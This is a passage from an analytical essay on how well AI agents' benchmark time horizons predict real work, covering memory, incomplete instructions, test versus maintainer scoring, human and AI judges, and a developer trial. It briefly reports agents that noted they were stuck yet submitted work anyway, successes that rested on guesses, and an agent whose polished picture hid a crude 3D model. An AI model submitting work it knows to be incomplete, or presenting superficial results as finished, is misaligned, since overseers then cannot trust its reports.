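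|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Exact log of earlier events | 82 |
| Singh's own system, which also sorts and checks memories | 83 |
| Mem0, a commercial memory service, set to store exact text | 97 |

Agents succeeded in 12% of attempts without memory and at most 54% with it. Using a simple log for memory worked about as well as Singh's more elaborate system.

The time a human would need is not constant in this study, and it isn't clear what it should be. Someone who had worked on the earlier sessions could look up the code word in a minute, while a contractor without the notes could never finish.

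Memory helps much less when the instructions already contain what the agent needs. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, solve earlier tasks from a repository, save what it learned, and then attempt a later task from SWE-bench Verified. On 133 tasks that it had usually failed in preliminary runs, it solved 35.3% without memory and up to 42.6% with it. That gain of 0.3 logits is equivalent to a horizon about 1.4 times as long.

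Chen and colleagues also varied the history of earlier tasks while keeping the target tasks the same. With 3 to 10 related earlier tasks, five memory systems averaged 39.9%. Adding unrelated tasks, for a total of 7 to 21, lowered the average to 38.8%. With the longest histories, of 13 to 35 tasks, it was about 40%. On 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve without memory, success was 94.0% without it and between 93.3% and 94.9% with it. Longer histories therefore did little harm, at least up to 35 tasks, though a real project may have thousands.

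Memory did cause some new failures. The researchers found 115 cases where a remembered solution misled the agent, most often because the agent applied it to the wrong part of the program.

The agent took about a third fewer steps when it was given the full record of its earlier work instead of selected notes. The full record included which files the agent had opened and which attempts had failed, details the notes tended to omit. But the agent had to process up to seven times as much text, and the record would soon outgrow any context window.

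### Do newer models lose less?

Large codebases and long histories affect the doubling time only if they reduce newer models' performance by more or less than they reduce older models'. Most of these studies can't show whether they do. Al-Haque and Johnson tested one model, Chen and colleagues tested one, and the detailed HORIZON curves cover two models from 2025.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen quickly. The best model solved 43.6% of the public problems in September 2025, and a July 2026 paper by Jin and colleagues lists 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 came out some time before the paper, so this gain of about 0.85 logits took less than ten months. That is a rate of more than one logit a year, compared with about 1.7 on METR's tasks, though the two scores may come from different scaffolds. Progress on changes that involve many files is clearly fast, but we can't tell from these figures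 whether it is slower than METR's trend.

ChainSWE allows a more direct comparison. The table shows the success rate on the third bug in a chain, averaged over three ways of managing the agent's context.

| Model | On correct earlier fixes | On its own earlier fixes | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.4% | 20.6% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 59.1% | 21.6% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.3% | 15.1% | 1.9 |
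| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.0% | 24.5% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.0% | 24.0% | 2.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 66.3% | 19.6% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 28.2% | 2.1 |

The stronger models did not have smaller gaps, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost about as much as Opus 4.5. This is consistent with a fixed penalty, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. But the two Claude models came out less than a year apart and differ little in ability even on correct code. With 97 chains, a difference of less than about 0.9 logits between their gaps could easily be chance.

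GPT-5.5 was the only model that clearly benefited from keeping the record of earlier sessions. Its overall success rate when building on its own earlier fixes rose from 42.2% to 46.8%, while the rates for the other six models changed by no more than about two points. Future models may make better use of a long record, but one model's improvement isn't enough to establish a trend.

Facts that exist only in memory could affect the trend differently, by capping the time horizon, because even a better model can't work out a decision that nobody recorded. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project depends on one such decision a week and that an agent without memory guesses right half the time. Even if it never makes a programming mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing a one-week job and a 25% chance of completing a two-week job. Its 50% horizon on this project can't exceed one week, however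 much the model improves.

METR's horizon would keep doubling while the horizon on the project stayed at a week, so the gap between them would grow without limit. The one-week ceiling would barely affect models that reach only a few hours on METR's tasks. It would first limit the newest models, which have horizons of about a working week. Saving the decisions where the agent will find them removes the ceiling for both weak and strong models, so an employer doesn't have to wait for a better model.

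## Do agents do worse when the instructions are incomplete?

Most requests leave something out, and unrecorded decisions are an extreme case of this. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a review of the original SWE-bench in which engineers judged 76% of the issues at least somewhat underspecified. The engineers judged 39% too vague to tell what a successful solution would look like, and SWE-bench Verified leaves those out. To measure how much worse agents do when details are missing, researchers have removed information from complete tasks.

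### Four ways for instructions to fall short

One task in *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) is to write a function, parse_duration, for the web browser qutebrowser. The function converts a length of time from text into a number. The left column summarizes some of the real requirements, and the right column is an invented incomplete version.

| Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|
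| Add parse_duration to utils.py. It returns milliseconds. A plain number means seconds, so "60" gives 60000. Units may come in any order, so "1s1h" equals "1h1s". Negative and fractional values return −1. | Add a function that converts durations such as "1h30m" into a number. |

A programmer who has only the incomplete version might return seconds, or stop with an error when the value is negative. Both choices are sensible but would fail the tests.

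In this example, information is missing. Instructions can also fall short in other ways:

- They can have several readings. "Reject invalid durations" might mean returning −1 or stopping with an error.
- They can conflict, as when the text asks for milliseconds but the example gives seconds.
- The goal can change during the work, as when the user sees a first version and decides to allow fractions after all.

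Changing goals are the hardest of these to test. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, a simulated user reveals requirements one at a time and asks for revisions, but the final goal stays the same. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from real conversations between clients and freelancers, but keeps only the final version of any requirement the client changed.

### Why the same tasks matter

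When the same model attempts the same tasks with complete and incomplete instructions, the code, the tests and the difficulty of the programming stay the same, so a drop in success must come from the instructions or from chance. Two different benchmarks usually also differ in task length, field and scoring. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 of the 100 tasks in Li and colleagues' study when it had to get the details from a client, but it also failed 25 of them with complete requirements. Someone who compared the first result with a score from an easier benchmark would blame missing information for failures that had another cause.

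Some of DeepSWE's supposedly complete instructions may be incomplete too. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classified the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified.

Comparing agents on full and shortened instructions works only if both versions describe the same task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34. Removing the age limits leaves a complete request for all users, which is a different task, so the researchers filtered out such cases.

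### How much do agents lose?

This work started with *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to vague summaries. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who knew the full issue. When agents had to ask the user questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

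Later experiments used harder tasks and newer models. Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Li and colleagues used software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork.

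| Study | Model | Complete | Incomplete, nobody to ask | Incomplete, user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Pu and colleagues, MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | Near 0% | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | Near 0% | 9% |
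| Raghavendra and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | – | 27% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 48% | – | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 39% |

The losses differ so much mainly because the researchers chose how much to remove. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching, so they included a task only if agents almost never succeeded without asking questions. Pu and colleagues deliberately kept some gaps that agents could reliably fill by inference, in 35 of their 100 SWE-bench Pro variants. They also chose original tasks that their reference models had already solved, which explains the 100%. None of these figures measures the loss on a typical request at work. The summaries in *Ambig-SWE* probably overstate that loss, because real vague issues contain error messages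 and pieces of code more often than the summaries do.

The effect also depends on which part of the instructions is incomplete. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks and ran five models in four scaffolds on all of them. Nobody answered the agents' questions. When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57 percentage points less often. When a restriction was unclear or missing, such as a ban on reading certain files, they completed the task almost as often as with complete instructions, but compliance with the restriction fell by 73 points. The systems that did best with complete instructions did not always do best with incomplete ones, which generalizability theory calls an interaction between model and completeness. A ranking from fully specified tasks may therefore not hold for vague ones.

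Success rates can also overstate how far an employer could rely on an agent, because an automatic test gives full credit for a lucky guess. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks with missing, unnecessary or conflicting information. On the easier tasks, success rates fell by 5 to 25 points, depending on the model. In 22.7% of the remaining successes, the agent had not obtained the information its answer depended on.

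### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent with incomplete instructions has to notice the gap, ask a question that fills it, and use the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents notice the gap by giving them either a full issue or a summary and telling them to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. When the instructions stressed that success depended on asking, Sonnet 4's figure fell to 18%, but Qwen 3 Coder still never asked.

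An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the problem. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway, in 45% of one class of its failures.

Many of the questions agents do ask are of little use. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, only 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. Li and colleagues told agents to clarify the details before writing code, yet by the end of a typical conversation the client had fully explained only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

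Missing information also helps less the later an agent gets it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied the missing information at set points in a run. On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded on 78% of tasks when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, and on about 40% when they learned it after 70% of the run, no more than if they had never been told. Learning which data to use helped until about halfway through. But agents often can't see what is missing until they have started the task. On the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had just the written request.

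Agents are better at using an answer, at least when they get it before they start coding. Li and colleagues found that after a client had fully explained a requirement, models described it wrongly only 3 to 6% of the time and incompletely 2 to 15% of the time. Answers are harder to use when they arrive during the work. Letting two of these models ask questions while coding lowered one's success from 49% to 26% and the other's from 39% to 13%. Raghavendra and colleagues ran sessions in which the user volunteered corrections over many messages. Forgotten requirements and ordinary programming mistakes each made up about a third of the failure labels in those sessions.

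Agents therefore most often fail to find out what is missing when they have to take the initiative. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) supports this with planning problems in which a person has some of the facts the agent needs. Having to ask for those facts reduced every model's performance more than its mistakes in solving the problem once it knew all the facts.

### Have newer models improved?

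Newer models ask more questions. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of the summaries in *Ambig-SWE*, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4. On the *PersonaCUABench* tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. GPT-6 Astra also had the best result on the Upwork jobs, completing 67% after talking to the client.

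Some of agents' weakness with incomplete instructions comes from the scaffold. King and Flanigan replaced the issues in SWE-bench Verified with short opening requests and let agents talk to a simulated user. GPT-5-mini solved 34% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 59% in one that prompted it to list missing information and ask about it. Training can help too. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for asking useful questions on database tasks, and it then asked better questions on programming tasks as well.

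None of these studies tracks the gap in logits between complete and incomplete instructions over several years of models, so the gap's effect on the doubling time is unknown. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the two strongest models lost about 1.0 logits when instructions were incomplete, while the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost 0.2. If stronger models generally lost more, horizons on vaguely specified work would double more slowly than METR's. But with 75 tasks, the difference between those losses is only about two standard errors, and it is the largest among five models, so it may be due to chance.

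### What simulated users leave out

In all of these experiments, a language model or a prepared message stands in for the person who gave the instructions. The simulated user usually has the complete answer from the start, replies immediately, and never tires of questions. A real client may not know what they want until they see it, may answer the next day, or may be wrong.

Li and colleagues had a second model check each reply from the simulated clients before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about half of those it sent back contained errors. Removing these errors made the test fairer but less like real work, because real clients make mistakes too.

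Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. Trinh and colleagues' simulated user answers "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about one of the gaps prepared in the instructions, whereas a coworker might offer the missing fact without being asked. About 12% of the failure labels Raghavendra and colleagues assigned were for cases where the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement the agent missed.

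The choice of simulated user can therefore also affect the score. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 23% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 31% when GPT-5.5 did, though with only 75 tasks the difference could be due to chance. *SWE-Together* (2026) makes the simulation more realistic by basing its 109 tasks and the simulated user's goals on recorded coding sessions.

Answering an agent's questions also takes a real user's time. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions across 300 runs, compared with 266 when the user was a supervisor waiting to help. Asking questions recovered about 17 points of progress on the tasks with the executive, compared with 26 with the supervisor.

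### From a lower success rate to a shorter horizon

In METR's formula, a loss of c logits divides the horizon by 2^(c/b), where b is the slope in logits per doubling of task length. GPT-5.6 Luna's drop from 75% to 49% is a loss of 1.14 logits. With a slope of 0.6, that divides the horizon by 2^(1.14/0.6), or 3.7.

| Model | Change in success | Loss in logits | Horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
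| GPT-5.6 Luna, client to ask | 75% to 49% | 1.14 | 3.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, client to ask | 71% to 39% | 1.34 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, user to ask | 50.7% to 26.7% | 1.04 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5, user to ask | 48.0% to 24.7% | 1.03 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, nobody to ask | 75% to 6% | 3.85 | 85 |

If time horizons double every four months, incomplete instructions set an agent back by about seven to nine months of progress when it can ask someone for the missing information, and by more than two years when it can't. The success rate behind the second estimate is based on six solved tasks, so the estimated reduction in time horizon could easily be off by a factor of two. The formula can't be applied directly to the results of Pu and colleagues, because they count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

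The slope of 0.6 comes from METR's tasks, and nobody has measured it on these tasks. Luna's factor of 3.7 would be 7.2 with a slope of 0.4 and 2.7 with a slope of 0.8. The calculation also assumes that incomplete instructions cause the same loss on short and long tasks. Longer projects probably have more gaps, and agents do worse with more gaps. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of tasks with one piece of information removed and 38.7% with two. If longer projects do have more gaps, the horizon also doubles more slowly when instructions are incomplete.

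### How would people do?

People also fail, or take longer, when instructions are incomplete. Nobody could guess that parse_duration should return −1 for a negative value, so the factor of 85 mostly measures how much information the researchers withheld.

The factors in the table keep the human time for the complete version. If people take r times as long on the incomplete version, the horizon in their time is

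horizon on incomplete tasks = r × horizon on complete tasks / 2^(c/b)

If a freelancer needed twice as long because of questions and rework, Luna's horizon would be only 1.9 times shorter, and at 3.7 times as long it would not be shorter. The result also depends on whether the freelancer's time includes waiting for replies. METR averages only successful attempts, so its human times would not reflect an increase in the number of people who failed.

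The Upwork jobs are weak evidence that people cope fairly well with incomplete instructions. The freelancers started from incomplete requests, and clients paid at least $4,000 for each job, in eight or more stages. But Li and colleagues selected only jobs that had been paid for in this way, and the freelancers could ask questions throughout. The payments also can't be used to estimate how long people would take on the benchmark's versions of the jobs, because the researchers simplified them to run and test them locally. A fair comparison would give contractors the same shortened requests and the same client as the agents, and record how often they succeed and how long they take.

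## Does passing the tests mean the work is usable?

An agent can have complete instructions, pass every test and still produce work that isn't usable as it stands. In August 2025, METR had an agent add a function, sliceGraphemeClusters, to the JavaScript library stdlib. The function extracts part of a text without splitting emoji that the computer stores as several characters. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it included new character-counting code when the library already had a function for that, and the agent did not supply adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the change acceptable.

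### Algorithmic and holistic scoring

In algorithmic scoring, a program checks whether the work succeeded, usually by running tests, while in holistic scoring a person judges whether the whole result is usable. Tests are cheap and fast, but they check only what their author thought of and could express in code. A program can check that a function returns the right number, but it can't easily assess whether another programmer will understand the documentation or whether the design suits the rest of the project. It also won't detect that the work broke something no test covers.

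The scoring method is a part of the measurement that can vary, because a person could have judged the same runs that a program scored. To find out how much shorter METR's time horizons would be with a human judge, researchers have to score the same runs both ways.

### METR's study of 18 tasks

METR did this with 18 issues from its trial of experienced developers' productivity. Fifteen came from stdlib, which has eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' maintainers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, attempted the issues in a basic scaffold without seeing the tests.

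The AI passed the tests in 38% of runs (95% interval: 19% to 57%). METR's staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the tests had missed. Problems other than faults in core functionality were about as common in the runs that failed the tests.

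The agent passed the tests about as often as its time horizon predicts. A horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length imply a 44% success rate on 78-minute tasks. If a contractor would need 80 minutes longer than a maintainer, the predicted rate drops to 30%. The measured rate of 38% is consistent with both predictions.

None of the agent's 15 changes was ready to merge, which is enough to set an upper limit on its horizon but not to estimate it. The true share ready to merge could still be as high as about 18%. At the same slope, that would put the horizon at about 14 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for a 38% pass rate. Stricter scoring therefore probably shortened this agent's horizon at least threefold. The scores are out of date, since the model is nearly two years old.

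### How long do the repairs take?

The agent's work on sliceGraphemeClusters passes the tests, but a strict reviewer counts it as a failure. For someone deciding whether to use the agent, the 15 minutes needed to repair the work matter more than either result.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the 15 changes mergeable, or 26 minutes if the change had passed the tests. The maintainers took an average of 78 minutes to do the work from scratch. Starting from a change that passed would therefore save about two-thirds of that time, or 52 minutes, minus the time needed to read and check it. These figures are rough because METR's staff estimated the time needed for fixes by comparing the agent's change with the human one, and only four changes had passed.

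We don't know how repair time grows with the length of the task. If fixing the missing documentation and formatting takes 26 minutes on any task, that is only 5% of an eight-hour task. If repairs always take a third of the original time, the same task needs 2 hours and 40 minutes of human work after the agent has finished. The study's longest task took four hours, so we can't tell from its results.

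### What would maintainers accept?

In a larger study published in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 changes that agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

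The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. Judging by METR's averages, they accepted just under 40% of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. Even after adjusting for the rejected human changes, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing work. The reasons included untidy code and code that ignored the project's standards, but also changes that broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

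METR also calculated a time horizon from each kind of score. The human times are the engineers' estimates that come with SWE-bench.

| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

The ranking of the models also changes with the scoring method. GPT-5 has a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 when scored by the tests but a shorter one when scored by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between model and scoring method. A company that picks a model by its test scores may not get the one whose work its reviewers would accept most often.

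The individual ratios are unreliable. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate. A two-minute horizon is shorter than nearly all of the tasks. The average success rates give a steadier estimate. Agents succeeded on about 57% of issues when judged by the tests and 22% when judged by the maintainers, a gap of about 1.5 logits. With a slope of 0.6, that gap shortens the horizon about sixfold.

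### Are the maintainers too strict?

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. They were reviewing old issues without the automatic checks that a project normally runs, and people disagree about what is good enough. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, which raises it from 22% to about 33%. This reduces the gap with the tests to about 1.0 logits and the loss in horizon from sixfold to about threefold. Half of the apparent loss may come from a standard that merged human work often fails too.

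The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and gave the human changes an average of 90%. When METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so disagreement over small points doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

METR does not conclude that agents can't produce mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems, because an agent that leaves out documentation may simply not know that the project requires it. This is plausible, but instructions aren't always enough. In the August study, METR told the agent to run any formatting checks it found in the project, and about three-quarters of its changes still had formatting or similar problems.

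Some of a reviewer's demands can be written as tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this with requirements that maintainers raised in real code reviews, such as compatibility with older code. Many agent-written repairs passed the ordinary tests but failed the added ones. A program checks every repair against those requirements in the same way, so inconsistent reviewers can't explain the failures.

People would also need longer to meet a stricter standard. A METR baseliner can stop once the work passes the automated scoring, but someone doing the job to the stricter standard must also write documentation and satisfy a maintainer. If the stricter standard lowers an agent's success rate by 1.0 logits and makes the job take people 1.5 times as long, the horizon falls about twofold, instead of the threefold it would fall if human times stayed the same. On SWE-bench, the engineers estimated the human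 times once, and METR used those times for both kinds of scoring.

### When the tests or the reviewers are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in a code change are often too strict for a benchmark, because they were written to check one particular solution. A program that resolves the issue can fail because its error message is worded differently from that solution's.

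*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 90 changes to the web framework Django that had all passed the SWE-bench tests. Sixty of them failed a stricter set of tests. On closer inspection, 52 of the 60 were wrong and eight were correct. Seven of those eight had failed over details that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and one had failed because the test itself was broken. Of the 30 changes that passed both sets, three were wrong because they mishandled an input that no test covered.

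METR's March results assume that maintainers would reject everything the tests reject. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. Correcting for this made little difference to the results. But METR had not chosen these changes at random, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole benchmark flawed.

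Maintainers also sometimes accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes by agents that were meant to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 produced a gain by the researchers' criterion, while nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked. A maintainer's approval is better evidence than passing tests that a project will accept the work, but it doesn't prove that the work does what it was meant to do.

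### A constant factor or slower growth?

If stricter scoring divides every model's time horizon by three and horizons double every four months, models reach any given horizon about six months later than forecast. The delay keeps growing if stricter scoring reduces newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'.

In METR's March data, agents' adjusted success rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests (standard error 5.5). A constant penalty would produce most of that difference, even though it looks like a growing one. By the tests, success rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later. Subtracting a constant penalty of 1.0 logits from both gives 15% and 42%, which makes the gain about six points a year smaller. The other four points are smaller than the standard error.

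The difference also depends on which models and repositories are included. It shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best at their release. Progress measured by maintainers' decisions was slower than progress measured by tests in Sphinx and pytest, but faster in scikit-learn.

The horizons are no more conclusive. The ratio between the two horizons rises from 2 for the oldest model to 6 for the newest, but most of the rise comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose horizons are only four and two minutes. The ratio rises only from 5 to 6 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's central estimate is that the horizon takes 9.8 months longer to double when measured by the maintainers' decisions. The 95% interval runs from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer, and METR advises against drawing any conclusion from it.

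A constant penalty therefore fits the data, but so would one that grows moderately. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, when the best horizons on METR's own tasks were a few hours. Nobody has published the same comparison for agents that can do a week's work. The human changes in METR's sample averaged 17 lines, and a reviewer may find much more to object to in a week's work than in a change of that size.

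### Paid projects judged by people

A merged code change is still a small part of a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours. Three reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The reviewers agree 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page.

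The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

Scores are far higher on *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of office work in 44 occupations. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's document, spreadsheet or slides with a human expert's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's work was as good as or better than the human expert's in 74% of comparisons.

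The choice of judge or model can't explain this difference. People judge both benchmarks by comparing the agent's work with a professional's, and the same model, GPT-5.2, scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though at different reasoning settings. That gap is about 4.6 logits. The projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long, but at a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, that would account for only 1.2 logits.

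The kind of work probably explains much of the rest. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of visual and audio work, at which models are generally weaker, while GDPval is mostly research and writing. The index uses projects that freelancers did for real clients, whereas experts made up the GDPval tasks for the benchmark. The early agents on the index also lacked suitable tools, because Photoshop and some other design programs don't run on the Linux desktop they used. The first tests allowed only an hour per project.

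Neither benchmark covers high-context work, because both supply all the necessary information in one request and no client answers questions or asks for changes. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks, not that agents take over whole jobs. An expert comparison also doesn't test usability, since a report may be good enough to send even if it loses to an expert's, or may win on presentation despite containing a serious error.

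Scores from human judges on the index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than eight months. That is a gain of two logits, faster than the 1.7 logits a year on METR's software tasks. Some of the gain came from better conditions, because the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models stronger scaffolds, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until the first had improved it. The starting 2.5% also represents only about six projects. The conference version of *GDPval* (2026) describes scores on that benchmark as rising roughly linearly, which is compatible with an exponentially growing time horizon.

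These gains can't be turned into a doubling time because the Remote Labor Index has no meaningful 50% horizon. Agents succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. For example, models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that a professional writes down quickly. The labour-market tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied have no meaningful 50% horizon either.

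### AI judges and the apparent trend

Human review is slow and expensive, so researchers would like a model to do the judging. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, and adjusted it until, for four earlier models, it accepted about as many projects as people did, roughly 3%. The center then tested the judge on two newer models. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and the judge accepted 17.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.3% and 18.8%.

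In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and make a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around in it to notice this, and current agents are poor at using 3D software.

The judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did but exaggerated the progress between them. From the earlier models to the average of the two newer ones, success rose by about 0.8 logits in people's scores and 2.0 in the judge's. The scoring method therefore changed the measured trend as well as the level of success. The same problem could affect any benchmark that relies on a judge checked only against older models.

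GDPval's more recent results don't show what share of a model's work an employer could use. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses a model as the judge and rates models relative to one another, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600 points. A higher rating means that a model's work was judged better than other models' work.

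## Do time horizons predict what happens in working teams?

An agent can produce work that a reviewer accepts and still save the reviewer very little time. A time horizon measures how well an agent works alone on tasks that someone has already chosen and written down. A person's productivity gain also depends on how long they spend choosing the work, explaining it, and checking and repairing the result, and on how much of their day goes to work the agent doesn't do.

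### How a horizon can grow without much gain

An invented example shows how loosely the two are connected. A job takes a developer 60 minutes. If she hands it to an agent, she spends 10 minutes explaining it and 15 minutes checking the result, and if the agent fails, she does the whole job herself. When the agent succeeds with probability p, her average time in minutes is

25 + 60(1 − p)

The table uses METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling.

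| Agent's 50% horizon | Chance of success | Developer's average time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23% | 71 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 35% | 64 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50% | 55 minutes |
| 2 hours | 65% | 46 minutes |
| 8 hours | 86% | 34 minutes |
| 40 hours | 96% | 27 minutes |

An agent with a 15-minute horizon makes her slower. Increasing the horizon 40-fold, from one hour to 40 hours, only halves her time on the job, which can never fall below the 25 minutes she spends explaining and checking. To gain more, she has to hand over longer jobs, run several agents at once or check less carefully. The gain therefore depends on how people reorganize their work, which tests of an agent alone can't measure.

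### METR's trial of early 2025

METR directly measured AI's effect on developers' work in a randomized trial that ran from February to June 2025. According to the Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, the 16 participants were expert developers working on major open-source projects. They listed real tasks from their projects in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should have differed on average only in whether AI was available.

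The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Forecasts before the trial were for a speedup of 24% to 40%, and even afterwards the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The developers were free to ignore the AI on any task. If they could tell when it would slow them down, they would have lost almost no time, so a slowdown of this size suggests that they often misjudged when to use it. This is also a reason to distrust productivity figures based only on self-reports.

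At the time, the best models had time horizons of an hour or two. Becker, who worked on the trial, argues in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025) that reconciling benchmarks with the trial requires comparing what each rewards. METR's test tasks reward a program that passes, whereas these developers had to produce changes fit for a mature project. Horizons are also measured by how long tasks take newcomers, and these developers knew their projects, so a one-hour horizon could easily have corresponded to work that took them 15 minutes or less.

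### Why the follow-up was hard to read

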